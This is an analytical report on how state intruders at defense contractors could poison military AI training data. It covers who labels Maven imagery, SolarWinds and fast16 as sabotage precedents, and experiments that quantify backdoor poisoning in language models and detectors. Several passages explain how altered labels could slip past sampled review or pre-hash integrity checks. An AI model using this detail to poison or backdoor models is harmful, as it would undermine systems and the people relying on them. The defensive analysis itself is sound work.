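In February 2026, Google published a broader report on attacks against the defense industrial base. *Google Warns Chinese and Russian Hackers Are Targeting US Defense Companies* (Phillips, 2026) reports that China-linked groups were the most active by volume. They often enter aerospace and defense companies through edge devices and stay for a long time, according to SecurityWeek's *Hacktivists, State Actors, Cybercriminals Target Global Defense Industry, Google Warns*. Edge devices, such as firewalls and remote-access gateways, connect a company's network to the internet. An intruder who controls one can use it to steal logins, but still needs an account with write access to change a dataset.

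Some of the activity was only preparation. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the group Volt Typhoon examined the public login pages of North American military and defense contractors. Another group set up a website imitating a Ukrainian military AI company to spread malware that stole credentials from Android phones. The reported aim was again to collect information.

Attackers can also gain access by being hired. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Threats to the defense industrial base* names North Korean IT workers among the threats, and SecurityWeek reports that North Korean groups use such workers at defense firms for both espionage and income. A company that unknowingly hired one to maintain its datasets would give that person write access, and most protections against stolen accounts would not apply. Versioned storage and offline master copies would still help, as long as the same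 employee did not control them.

Intruders may also reach a contractor through its suppliers of software and office services. Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues describe China-linked intruders who use malware to keep their access to American organizations, including software providers and outsourcing firms. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, has been responding to these intrusions since March 2025. Yoder and colleagues warn that the intruders could use such companies to reach their customers. An intruder who compromises a provider that administers a contractor's storage may gain the rights needed to alter a dataset, even if the contractor protects its own administrators well.

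None of these accounts of contractor intrusions describes access to a classified system, and they mostly describe theft. Luke McNamara of Google's threat intelligence group argues in Help Net Security's *The defense industrial base is a prime target for cyber disruption* that intruders also establish access for use in a future war, when they could limit a country's ability to produce more weapons. If he is right, a state may hold write access for years without using it, so a lack of past tampering would be a poor guide to what it would do in a war.

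Such a plan would suit disrupting factories better than poisoning data, because shutting down a production line has an immediate effect, while changed labels matter only after the next retraining. A state that waited for a war before altering the launch tracks might find that the military was already using a model trained on unaltered tracks. To avoid this, it would have to make the changes in peacetime and risk exposing access that it wanted to save.

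Hackers have also begun to use AI tools against the defense sector. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports a November 13 FBI alert about ARTEX, an open-source security testing tool that attackers had used against defense and other organizations since at least August. *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a case in the American aerospace industry, which is not in itself evidence that anyone reached classified systems. It also reports that Chinese and North Korean hackers use AI to analyze stolen information. AI could help an intruder find a training set by speeding up the sorting of file lists, which Su did by hand. The attack tools are less suited to tampering with a training set, because the intruder has to remain unnoticed until the next training run and the tools, according to Google,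 currently "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. Google's researchers expect the tools to become stealthier.

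## Who holds and labels military training data

Published accounts of break-ins at defense contractors rarely identify the data on the affected servers. Contract announcements and audits help show which contractors may hold military training data, because they name companies that the government pays to prepare it. The public record is most complete for satellite and drone imagery, where one labeling contract can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Sources on missile warning name some of the companies, but whether those companies keep their data on classified systems must largely be inferred.

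### From Project Maven to Sequoia

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to develop software that could search drone footage and satellite images for people and objects of interest. Palantir and Google were among the first partners, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a study for the Brennan Center for Justice. Toh and Ayoub report that the military has used Maven's software to identify targets for strikes in Iraq, Syria, Yemen and Ukraine. Commanders should confirm each suggested target themselves, but Toh and Ayoub warn that commanders may become too willing to accept the software's suggestions. A wrong label in Maven's training data could therefore lead to a strike on the wrong target.

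*Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022), a report by the Defense Department's Office of Inspector General, lists some of Maven's early contractors. Between September 2018 and February 2020, ECS Federal received three contracts, MORSE Corporation received one, and Carnegie Mellon University led a group of academic institutions under a cooperative agreement. Most of the technical detail in the published report is blacked out. These organizations probably handled training data, but the report does not establish which of them labeled it.

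The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which turns satellite and aerial imagery into intelligence for commanders, took over Maven's imagery work in January 2023, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. NGA's *Contract Announcements* lists a one-year, $24 million "bridge" contract for Scale AI to label Maven's data from July 2024. Agencies normally use bridge contracts to keep a service running until they can award a longer contract. In September 2025, NGA awarded a much larger labeling contract, Sequoia, to Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company founded in 2020.

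Sequoia has a ceiling of $708.3 million, though NGA may order much less. When it invited bids, NGA (2024) planned to place orders for up to seven years. Spending the full amount over seven years would average about $101 million a year, roughly four times the value of Scale AI's contract. The work extends beyond Maven to other NGA and Defense Department programs, including software that processes text. One company's labels could therefore be used to train many models, and an intruder who altered them would not need a separate break-in for each one.

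Enabled Intelligence's partners include BAE Systems, Whiteboard Federal and Vantor, according to Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract* (2025). In August 2024 Vantor, then called Maxar Intelligence, won a contract worth about $359 million to deliver commercial satellite images to NGA, so it both supplies images and belongs to the labeling team. Each partner may hold part of the training data, but how they divide the work is not public.

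Enabled Intelligence may also have inherited older labels, since Maven had already produced millions of them and NGA would have had little reason to throw them away. It can check its own employees' work from the first day, but it would have to trust the older labels or pay people to review them again.

Scale AI probably still holds military training data too. Axios' *Scale AI strikes deal with Pentagon* (2025) describes a five-year agreement worth up to $100 million, which began with a $40.7 million project to provide AI-ready data. The Pentagon raised the ceiling to $500 million in May 2026, according to a post on Scale AI's website, *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million* (Harris, 2026). Intelligence Community News' *Scale AI announces expanded CDAO agreement* explains that the agreement covers labeling and that any part of the Defense Department can use it. The higher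 ceiling suggests strong demand, but it does not show how much of the work is labeling.

### The people who draw the labels

Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, told reporters that a person labels an object by identifying it and recording it in a form the model can use (Defense One, 2024). An annotator working on aircraft, for example, might draw a rectangle around each one and choose its type from a list. The label consists of four numbers for the rectangle's position and size, and a code for the type. If the annotator leaves an aircraft unlabeled, whether by mistake or on purpose, the training algorithm usually treats that part of the image as background, so the model learns to ignore something it should detect.

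Enabled Intelligence's job advertisement *Geospatial AI Data Annotator* gives some idea of who labels military training data. The job is on site in Falls Church, Virginia, and pays $20 to $24, presumably an hour. Annotators handle unclassified, sensitive and classified data. They must be US citizens and eligible for a Top Secret clearance that also covers sensitive compartmented information, a category of closely held intelligence. Because the requirement is to be eligible for the clearance rather than to hold it already, new employees may start on unclassified images while the government investigates their backgrounds, though the advertisement does not describe such an arrangement.

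These requirements make it harder for a foreign service to place someone in the company. They offer much less protection against an outsider who steals an annotator's password, because the account belongs to someone the company has already vetted.

Rapid hiring could make such an intruder harder to notice. Enabled Intelligence doubled its workforce in the last week of October 2025 and doubled it again by early November, according to the company profile *This A.I. Startup Hiring Neurodivergent Workers Beats Scale AI*. Roughly three-quarters of its employees would then have been there for only a few weeks. Supervisors can spot odd behavior on an account more easily when they know what its owner normally does, and they had little such history for most of these employees.

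NGA's own analysts also supply labels. They record what they see in images in a structured form, and the agency is working to improve how those records are converted into labels. An analyst who records a ship for an intelligence report may therefore create a training example without drawing a rectangle to label it. Someone who altered the conversion software could mislabel many examples that analysts had recorded correctly.

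### Checking labels and checking models

A labeling company can check quality by giving the same image to two annotators and comparing their answers. For rectangles, a common measure is intersection over union, which is the area that both rectangles cover divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the annotators each draw a 10-by-10-pixel square around the same small aircraft, one two pixels to the right of the other. The squares share 80 pixels and together cover 120, so the score is about 0.67. A company that accepts scores above 0.5 would accept these squares. It would catch a disagreement about the aircraft's type by comparing the type codes that the annotators entered.

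Labeling everything twice roughly doubles the cost, so a company may recheck only a random sample. If reviewers recheck a share q of the labels, the chance that they check none of k altered ones is about (1 − q)^k. With a 5 percent sample, they would check none of ten altered labels about 60 percent of the time, and none of fifty about 8 percent of the time. Reviewers who found one or two might well assume the labeler was careless and correct them without looking for an intruder.

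The timing of the review matters more than the size of the sample. If reviewers check labels only when annotators submit them, they will miss any edits an intruder later makes to the stored labels, even if they check every label. The public announcements do not describe the checks that Sequoia requires, and NGA posted the full request for bids only on a classified site.

More is public about how the government supervised Maven's developers. According to DoD OIG, the Maven team met with contractors at least weekly and regularly inspected the algorithms' performance during each round of fielding and testing. Developers produced an improved algorithm every six months. If an intruder had altered stored labels, up to six months might therefore have passed before a new version was trained on them, and the team could have inspected the current model several times before the altered labels affected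 any model.

The inspector general concluded that the team supervised the contracts successfully but had not written down its methods. The team supplied written procedures in October 2021, and the inspector general considered the matter closed. The lack of written procedures was mainly a risk to continuity when staff left, and it is weak evidence that anyone overlooked tampering.

NGA has since started a pilot program to accredit computer-vision models. Whitworth said in GovCIO Media's *NGA Goes Big on Data Labeling Amid AI Development* that the program would hold every model to the same standards, such as those for accuracy and location errors. Accreditation could catch a model trained on bad labels if the testers used correct ones.

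### Networks and storage

Some of this labeling takes place on classified systems. Breaking Defense says Enabled Intelligence specializes in labeling for classified systems, and Scale AI's agreement allows the Pentagon to use the company's products on top secret networks.

Other military images probably stay on unclassified networks. Enabled Intelligence's annotators work with unclassified data, and commercial satellites produce many images that are not secret. In a separate program to monitor economic activity, companies such as BlackSky and BAE Systems sell NGA analysis that they produce from unclassified commercial imagery on unclassified networks, though this does not establish where Maven's labels are stored. Labels can be more sensitive than the images, because a list of the objects that NGA has taught its software to find at an airfield reveals more than a public photograph of the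 airfield.

The company that labels an image may not own the machine that stores it. Toh and Ayoub note that Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. If one of these clouds stores training data, administrators at the cloud company, the labeling company and the government may each control part of the access to it.

NGA also plans a common platform to manage labels, models and detections (the objects its models pick out in new images). Keeping these together would make it easier to trace a wrong detection to the labels behind it. But an intruder who took over one powerful account might be able to alter a label and then edit the records of the models that used it to hide the change. Separate permissions for each task would reduce that risk.

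The Defense Department inspector general's *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (2020) examined four parts of the department and two contractors. All six had applied security controls inconsistently, according to the summary in the later Maven report. The inspector general recommended that the military services fix weaknesses in how they monitored their networks for unusual activity and how they secured data centers, server racks and the keys to them.

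Both weaknesses could make it easier to alter data. Monitoring might reveal that an annotator's account had changed thousands of labels overnight. Someone who can open a server rack may be able to bypass the network permissions that limit what accounts can do. But the audit is more than six years old, and the organizations may have fixed the problems. The later summary does not name the two contractors or report that anyone had altered their data.

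### The Schemata flaw

An intruder may not need an administrator's account if a company's software doesn't check what ordinary accounts are allowed to do. In May 2026 the security news site CyberScoop reported such a flaw at Schemata, a small contractor whose AI-powered platform trains military personnel, in *A DOD contractor’s API flaw exposed military course data*. According to the article, an open-source security testing project called Strix found that an ordinary account could retrieve other customers' records through Schemata's API, the interface that programs use to exchange data, because the server did not properly check whether the account was allowed to see them.

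The exposed material included a virtual course for naval maintenance personnel, a course containing Army manuals on handling explosive ordnance, and hundreds of user records that linked people to their bases. The courses were meant to train people, and nothing in CyberScoop's account suggests that anyone used them to train a recognition model.

Strix retrieved records and Schemata acknowledged the exposure, which is strong evidence that an outsider could read the data. There is weaker evidence that an outsider could change it. Strix reported that some routes "appeared" to be write-enabled, meaning that a request might have modified or deleted a course, but CyberScoop notes that Strix's account does not mention any destructive testing. A server can accept a type of request and still reject a particular change, so without a test, write access is plausible but unproven. Schemata said it had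 no evidence that any third party had used the flaw to access customer data.

Strix first contacted Schemata on December 2, 2025, and Schemata acknowledged the exposed interfaces 150 days later, on May 1, 2026. Strix said it tried repeatedly in December to find out where to send the details. Schemata said it fixed the problem the day it received usable information. Either way, the flaw stayed open for about five months. A similar flaw in a labeling platform could have lasted through most of a six-month Maven development cycle.

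Schemata also advertises a product that turns technical orders and standard procedures into AI guidance for people repairing military vehicles. The product may look up passages in the manuals when someone asks a question. If so, an altered manual could produce wrong advice immediately, without any retraining, even if the manual was written for people and never used as training data. CyberScoop does not connect the flaw to this product.

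### How missile warning differs

Northrop Grumman and SciTec both wrote missile-warning software and probably needed real or simulated infrared data to test it. Either company may also keep a labeled training set on its own machines, but this is less certain because it could have done the work inside a government system.

More companies may need such data as the Pentagon expands missile defense. Toh and Ayoub report that Congress has appropriated $25 billion for Golden Dome, a planned shield that will rely on AI to detect and counter missiles aimed at the United States. They also note that Maven now uses data from infrared sensors. Maven probably uses this data mainly to find objects on the ground in darkness or bad weather, so it is not good evidence that Maven's annotators label missile launches.

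Missile-warning labels probably come from different people. Someone with training can often recognize an aircraft in a photograph, but confirming what a moving infrared source was may require radar data or a known launch time. A contractor that takes its labels from Space Force operations does not need a large team of annotators. The false-track project seems to have gotten at least some of its labels this way.

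There is also less data. At the monthly rate Sodders reported, the Space Force would collect about 78,000 tracks a year, compared with the millions of labels Maven has generated. A few engineers could manage the smaller set, and fewer people would need permission to change it.

Imagery is therefore the easier target on the first of the five conditions. Several companies work on it and at least some of it is probably unclassified, so an intruder has more places to look. Missile-warning data is more likely to stay on classified systems. This is an inference from what the data reveals, and it may not hold for simulated tracks or for extracts that a company uses to test software. If a contractor keeps such extracts on an unclassified network, their safety depends on the contractor's ordinary security, which later audits of missile-defense contractors examined.

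The second condition is also easier to meet for imagery, at least for a few labels, because every annotator needs write access to some of the labels. Far fewer accounts probably have write access to a missile-warning training set.

An imagery annotator's account may give control over only a small part of the data. An annotator who draws 500 rectangles a day for 250 days a year would draw 125,000, about 6 percent of a set of two million, and the company could limit the account to the images assigned that week. An engineer with write access to a whole set of missile tracks could change any of its few real launches. Imagery also has scarce examples, such as a new type of aircraft that appears in a few dozen pictures, and a single annotator may have labeled most of those.

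## Sabotage that changed software or calculations without being noticed

An intruder who can edit a contractor's labels still needs the edited labels to be used in a training run without anyone noticing. Two operations against software came close to doing this. In the SolarWinds compromise of 2020, Russian intelligence added code to a SolarWinds product, which the company then signed and sent to thousands of customers. In an older operation called fast16, malware falsified the results of engineering simulations, and researchers did not explain it publicly until 2026.

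### How altered code got a genuine signature

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, software that organizations use to monitor and manage their networks. Intruders entered SolarWinds' systems as early as January 2019, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The US government later identified the intruders as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* describes at least nine months of surveillance before October 2019, when the intruders tested whether they could add code to Orion. They began adding malicious code in February 2020.

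The intruders did this without touching the company's stored source code, so anyone who read that code afterwards would have found nothing wrong. They put a tool on the build server, which turns source code into the program that customers install. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes how the tool checked every second whether a build was running. When it found a build of Orion, it replaced one source file with a version containing the malicious code, waited for the build to finish and put the original back.

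Much of the tool's design went into avoiding errors. Before swapping the file, the tool checked that the original was the exact version its makers expected, because a mismatch could break the build and prompt developers to investigate. The malicious code also switched off compiler warnings about itself.

SolarWinds then released the result as its own software. *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* (Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin, 2020) describes the altered component as a version of a digitally signed part of Orion. Customers can use a digital signature to confirm who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not to check whether somebody changed it before it was signed.

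Customers could download the altered updates from late March to early June 2020. After installation, the malicious code stayed dormant for about two weeks before it began collecting information. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the updates, but SolarWinds estimates that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 of them. Some customers never installed the updates, some ran them on servers without internet access, and the intruders ignored most of the rest. GAO reports that the victims included nine federal agencies.

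Stubbs and Satter of Reuters reported that the campaign went unnoticed for almost nine months. The security company FireEye detected an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020 and later told SolarWinds about Orion, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*. FireEye published the discovery on December 13 in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020). SolarWinds' own checks had missed the change to its software, and the warning came from a victim investigating a break-in. A poisoned classifier would leave fewer such clues, because it makes wrong predictions without contacting anyone outside.

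### Data altered before the first integrity check

The hashes and signatures that NSA recommends for training data, like SolarWinds' signature, can't detect tampering that happened before they were created. If an intruder changes eight labels at a supplier before the supplier computes the dataset's hash, the hash will still match when the prime contractor checks it on delivery and again before each training run.

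An intruder could also alter the data a contractor trains on while leaving the stored originals intact, just as SolarWinds' stored source code was clean. Before training, a program often converts the sensor readings to a standard format, cuts out the relevant part and attaches the labels. If an intruder altered that program's output, comparing the stored labels with a backup would reveal no difference. The contractor would need a hash of the exact files used in training and some way to show that they were correctly produced from the originals.

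SolarWinds now builds its software in three environments with separate logins and compares the results. A contractor could do something similar by preparing its training set on two separate systems. It would have to make any random choices, such as which examples to set aside for testing, the same way on both, so that the results would match if no one had tampered with them. This would expose tampering with the preparation step, but not a label that was already wrong in the original data, because both systems would copy it.

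The comparison with SolarWinds is weakest on the fourth of the five conditions, that the model learns the change. CrowdStrike classifies the swap of the SolarWinds source file as manipulation of stored data, and changing a label would belong in the same category, but its effect would be much less certain. Once the tool had swapped the file and the build had succeeded, the malicious code was certain to be in the product. In training, all the other examples also shape the model, so eight false labels may leave it nearly unchanged.

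### fast16 and false results from simulations

SentinelLABS's *Mystery Shadow Brokers Reference Reveals High-Precision Software Sabotage 5 Years Before Stuxnet* (2026) describes malware whose main parts date from the summer of 2005. Its most important part, a driver (a program that runs deep inside Windows), changed the instructions of certain other programs in memory when the computer loaded them. Most of the changes redirected the programs' flow, as other malware does, but one block of code rescaled numbers in three of a program's internal arrays. SentinelLABS concluded that the aim was to make calculations come out wrong.

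To identify the programs the driver targeted, the researchers turned its 101 rules for recognizing code into search patterns and ran them on a large collection of software from the period. Fewer than ten files matched two or more patterns, and these were specialized tools for fields such as civil engineering and physics. The strongest matches included LS-DYNA, which engineers use to simulate crashes and explosions.

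The malware also copied itself to other computers on the same network. An engineer who doubts a result may run the calculation again on a second machine, and SentinelLABS infers from the malware's design that the spread made both machines more likely to give the same wrong answer. The rest of the design was just as careful. For example, the malware avoided spreading from computers where it found any of 18 security products.

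Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), an independent analysis from the same month, found that the code left low values alone, reduced higher ones linearly and held the highest at a fixed level. Its settings included the numbers 19, 48 and 60, in a unit that Reversemode could not identify. Reversemode thought LS-DYNA was a likely target but had no solid evidence.

Symantec's *Fast16*, a later analysis, confirmed that the malware targeted LS-DYNA and a similar program, AUTODYN. Symantec found that the malware interfered only with simulations of high explosives, and only when the density of the simulated material passed 30 grams per cubic centimeter. Symantec concluded that the material was uranium and that the target was nuclear weapons research. The 19 in Reversemode's list fits this conclusion, since uranium has a density of about 19 grams per cubic centimeter at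 ordinary pressure.

Symantec's figures make it possible to calculate how large the errors were. For LS-DYNA, the malware multiplied the calculated stresses, which represent the pressure in the material, by a factor that fell from 1 at a density of 30 to 0.01 at a density of 60. Between those points, the factor at density ρ was

m(ρ) = 1 − 0.99 × (ρ − 30) / 30.

At a density of 33, m is about 0.90, so the stresses came out roughly 10 percent too low. The AUTODYN rules used other slopes, which would have lowered the output by 6 to 27 percent at the same density. When Symantec tested the LS-DYNA version at that density, the simulated material compressed more than it should have.

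Three separate analyses of the code support one another and give strong evidence that fast16 was designed to falsify simulations. The evidence about its effects is much weaker, because none of the three identifies a confirmed victim or shows that a false result misled anyone. SentinelLABS cites public reporting that links LS-DYNA to Iranian nuclear weapons research. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, judges that the malware was probably American and that its operators used it against Iran, but the technical analyses do not prove either point.

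The engineers may have noticed that something was wrong. The malware had rules for up to ten versions of the simulation software, and its makers seem to have added rules for an older version after those for a newer one. Symantec suggests that the users may have gone back to the older version after seeing strange results. The sabotage could then have slowed their work even if they never believed the false numbers.

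For military AI, fast16 matters most where developers train on simulated data. If malware altered the simulator's calculations, the labels could all be correct but attached to wrong readings. A hash of the output would not reveal the error, because it would be computed from the altered readings. Rerunning the simulation on another computer on the same network might not reveal it either, but running it on a separate network or comparing the results with a few real launches could. The 2005 driver will not run on Windows 7 or later, and Symantec does not know whether a modern version exists.

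Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iranian uranium centrifuges, falsified readings from real equipment. A summary by the training organization SANS quotes the journalist Kim Zetter's account that Stuxnet raised the pressure inside centrifuges and made them spin out of control while sending operators false data that made the machines look fine. If the plant had later used logs of these false readings to train software to recognize failing centrifuges, the software would have learned to classify failing centrifuges as healthy.

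### Whether anyone has altered military training data

None of the contractor intrusions described earlier involved a confirmed change to training data. Two articles that would be more persuasive with such a case don't cite one either. One of them, *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by Army Reserve captain Scott Pleasants, warns that foreign states will attack American military AI, partly by poisoning its training data. Its main precedent is a 2022 attack on Ukraine's power grid, in which the Russian military hacking group Sandworm used the grid's own management software to trip circuit breakers. That attack shows that a state will patiently study a system and turn it against its owner, but the article relies on academic research for its discussion of poisoning.

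In the other article, *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Lieber Institute, 2025), the Army lawyer Major Aaron Conti argues that the United States should poison its rivals' military AI. He writes that using human agents to do this is "not hypothetical," and supports this by saying that more than 90 percent of Chinese students who come to the United States for AI doctorates stay after graduating. That may show an opportunity to recruit people, but not that anyone has carried out such an operation.

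A lack of public cases is only weak evidence that no tampering has happened. For a case to become public, someone has to notice that a model performs badly, trace the problem to altered data, and publish a finding that may be classified. The problem could be hard to trace because, as Pleasants notes, a poisoned model's failures can look like a software defect or ordinary drift (the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change).

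If each of these three steps has a 50 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have, only one case in eight would become public. Someone who first estimated a 20 percent chance that a single case had occurred, and then heard of none, should lower that estimate only to about 18 percent.

The lack of public cases is better evidence that tampering is uncommon. With the same invented odds, the chance that 20 independent cases would all stay hidden is about 7 percent. Real cases might not be independent, since one skilled group could be responsible for all of them and hide them equally well.

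fast16 shows how long sabotage can go unrecognized. Somebody uploaded one of its files to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, almost ten years before SentinelLABS explained what it did, and hardly any antivirus product flagged it. The name also appeared in NSA files that leaked in 2017, in a list that told operators how to treat other malware they came across. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on." A survey of known attacks on engineering simulations written in 2025 would probably have left it out. Project Maven started only in 2017, so investigators have had much less time to discover any tampering with its data.

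### Whether a foreign service would want to tamper

In September 2015 James Clapper, then the Director of National Intelligence, warned Congress that hackers might turn to changing data. The written version, *Worldwide Cyber Threats* (Clapper, 2015), says cautiously that "we might also see more" operations that alter information to make it less accurate or reliable. Clapper was more definite when he spoke to the House Intelligence Committee, and SecurityWeek's *US Intelligence Official Warns Evolving Cyber Threats* quotes him as saying he believed "the manipulation and deletion of data" would come next. Just Security's *Cybersecurity U.S. Intelligence Community's 2015 Worldwide Threat Assessment* quotes the cautious wording from that year's threat assessment too, so it was more than a passing remark. The warning was about cyber operations in general and did not single out contractors or AI.

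Clapper also pointed out that an attacker would have to get past existing checks on data, such as market monitoring and clearing in finance. When a bank sells shares, the buyer and the clearing house keep their own records of the trade, so a change to the bank's copy will not match theirs. The label on a missile track may exist in only one table, which would make training data an easier target than financial records unless the developer keeps an independent copy of the labels.

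The SolarWinds intrusion supports only part of the warning. Russian intelligence altered software that customers trusted, but GAO concluded that the primary purpose was espionage, even though the access would have allowed far more destructive operations inside federal agencies. This is some of the better evidence that a state able to tamper with systems will often prefer to keep spying.

Conti makes the opposite case, arguing that poisoning takes few resources to carry out but many to detect and repair, and that an enemy that stops trusting its targeting software may fall back on slower human decisions. He wants the United States to use poisoning as covert action under Title 50 of the US Code, which requires the president's approval and notice to Congress. These are one officer's views, not American policy, but the same reasoning would appeal to a foreign intelligence service that had broken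 into an American contractor. Conti expects rivals to try poisoning, and considers the United States particularly vulnerable because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign-derived datasets.

One objection is that tampering puts a valuable source of intelligence at risk. A service that can read a contractor's files every month learns about each new sensor as the company develops it. If the service changes some labels, an engineer may notice and start an investigation that ends its access. Services also lose access in other ways. Clapper told Congress that the United States had recently lost some of its own technical sources because of leaks and better foreign defenses. Such losses give a service reason to protect the access it still has, especially at a company with years of secret work ahead.

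The objection is much weaker when intruders expect to lose access anyway, perhaps because the contractor has begun removing their malware. A contractor that discovers an intruder should therefore check not only for stolen files but also for changes made to its datasets in the last days before it shuts the intruder out.

fast16 also weakens the objection. Its rules for up to ten versions of the software suggest that its makers tracked what the engineers were using for years while they sabotaged the work. If so, they managed to tamper without losing their source. They also needed spying to make the sabotage possible, since Symantec emphasizes how much they knew about the simulations. The 2018 theft of sensor data from the Navy's contractor could have been preparation for tampering, or the thieves may have wanted nothing more than the data. The theft would look the same in either case.

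A stronger objection is that the effects of poisoning are hard to predict. The makers of fast16 could run LS-DYNA on their own computers and see what their formula did to the results. Even so, people who have studied the case disagree about what its victims saw. Zetter writes that fast16 made engineers think their tests had gone badly when they may have gone well. Reversemode guessed that it made a material look stronger than it was. Symantec leaves open whether it made designs that would have failed appear to work, or designs that would have worked appear to fail.

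Someone who poisons training data has to predict more with less information. The developer may add new examples, drop old ones or change the type of model before the next training run. The attacker may never learn whether the change to the data had any effect. Conti himself claims only that corrupted data "may statistically increase the likelihood of misidentification."

The benefits Conti describes are also hard to achieve at the same time. If the poisoning stays hidden, the model makes mistakes but its users may go on trusting it. If they discover it, they may stop trusting the model, but they can also restore clean data and shut the intruder out. Conti could reply that users lose trust in a model whenever it performs badly, whether or not they know why. That is plausible for drone software that misidentifies vehicles every week, but less so for a launch classifier, because real launches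 are so rare that a planted blind spot might go unnoticed until the attack it was meant to hide. A state planning that attack could not safely test the blind spot beforehand, and it would still have to deal with the ground radars.

Spying is therefore probably more useful than tampering for most intruders at most contractors. Tampering makes more sense against one valuable system that the service already understands well, or when war is close or the intruders are about to lose access. It also makes more sense if a small change is enough, because an engineer is less likely to notice eight altered tracks than 8,000.

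## Experiments on how much altered data it takes

In 2025 and 2026, several teams measured how much training data an attacker must alter to change a model's behavior, and their results varied widely. In one set of language models, 250 documents were enough, but altering a fifth of the training images in a set of military vehicle photographs had little effect. Much of the difference probably comes from whether the unaltered examples contradict what the attacker is trying to teach.

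### Backdoors in language models

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the settings that training adjusts). The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training text. If the poisoning worked, the model would write normally until a prompt contained a trigger phrase, and then produce gibberish.

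The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The team measured success by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success, and the rises exceeded 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1 percent, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

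The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the backdoor made a model switch from English to German. The same was true in fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further for a particular task. Raising the number of clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely reduced the attack's success. Fine-tuning is closer to a defense contractor's work than training a model from scratch. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied this route less than poisoning of the public web.

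Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, and the team leaves open whether more complicated ones would need more altered data. They also did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, but a contractor would not get that benefit if it retrained on a dataset that still contained the altered examples.

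In the policy report *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) take the result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison language models of any size. This goes beyond the evidence, since the largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters and many models now in use are far larger.

The result is even less certain to apply to a launch classifier. Adding clean text probably made so little difference partly because the trigger phrase appeared nowhere in it, so no clean document showed the model what should follow the phrase. But if an attacker relabels ordinary launches as wildfires, every correctly labeled launch trains the model toward the right answer. The false-track study set may also have held only about 83 launches, in which case an intruder could not mislabel 250 of them.

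The form of the trigger also matters, because a typed phrase can be identical every time, but a sensor records the same object differently as the distance, angle and weather change. Experiments on radio signals and images are a better guide than experiments on text to whether a model can learn a trigger under those conditions.

### Radio signals and images

*Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) describes an attack on software that identifies how a radio signal encodes its information. In simulations, the attack succeeded about 95 percent of the time after poisoning 5 percent of the training data. Two earlier attacks needed to poison 12 and 15 percent to do as well. Success stayed above 92 percent even when the noise was stronger than the signal, so noise alone does not protect a sensor classifier. But 5 percent of 100,000 tracks is 5,000,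 about 60 times the estimated number of launches in the false-track study set.

The Dutch research organization TNO ran a more directly military experiment, described in *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 1,456 public photographs of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They added a small patch to some of the training images and labeled the objects in those images as trucks. They then checked how often the trained models mistook other objects for trucks when the patch appeared. The table gives their results for YOLOv10, a widely used object detector, across nine patch sizes. The F1 score combines precision and recall.

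| Training images altered | Attack success | F1 on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 94.9% |
| 20% | 5–10% | 88–92% |
| 30% | 17–39% | 80–86% |
| 40% | 37–50% | 65–77% |

An older detector, YOLOv3, reached 52 percent success with 40 percent of the images altered, but its F1 score fell from 94.2 to 71.5 percent. In many cases, the models mistook clean images for trucks about as often as patched ones. They seem to have learned from the false labels to classify many things as trucks, rather than to associate the patch with trucks, which makes the attack easy to notice. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that people could find mislabeling on this scale by inspecting the data or testing the model on correctly labeled images.

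The set was small, most of the photographs were taken from the ground, and the team added the patches digitally. The results might differ for drone footage of a vehicle with a painted marking. Still, there must have been hundreds of altered images at the highest rate, so Souly's figure of 250 does not apply to every kind of model.

Altering data gave erratic results in a broader set of tests too. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) tried to make detectors miss objects that carried a trigger. One method that altered only the training data hid 94 percent of the marked traffic signs from one detector and 4 percent from another. On photographs of real signs with physical triggers, the same method hid about 70 percent from the first and less than 1 percent from the second. Altering more of the data either did not help enough or damaged the detector's normal performance.

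A foreign service that altered a contractor's images would therefore need to know which type of detector the contractor planned to train, and even then might have to experiment. Liezenga and colleagues saw no clear pattern in which patch sizes worked, and they doubt a real adversary would have the chance for trial and error. However, a service that had stolen a full copy of the dataset could practice on its own computers.

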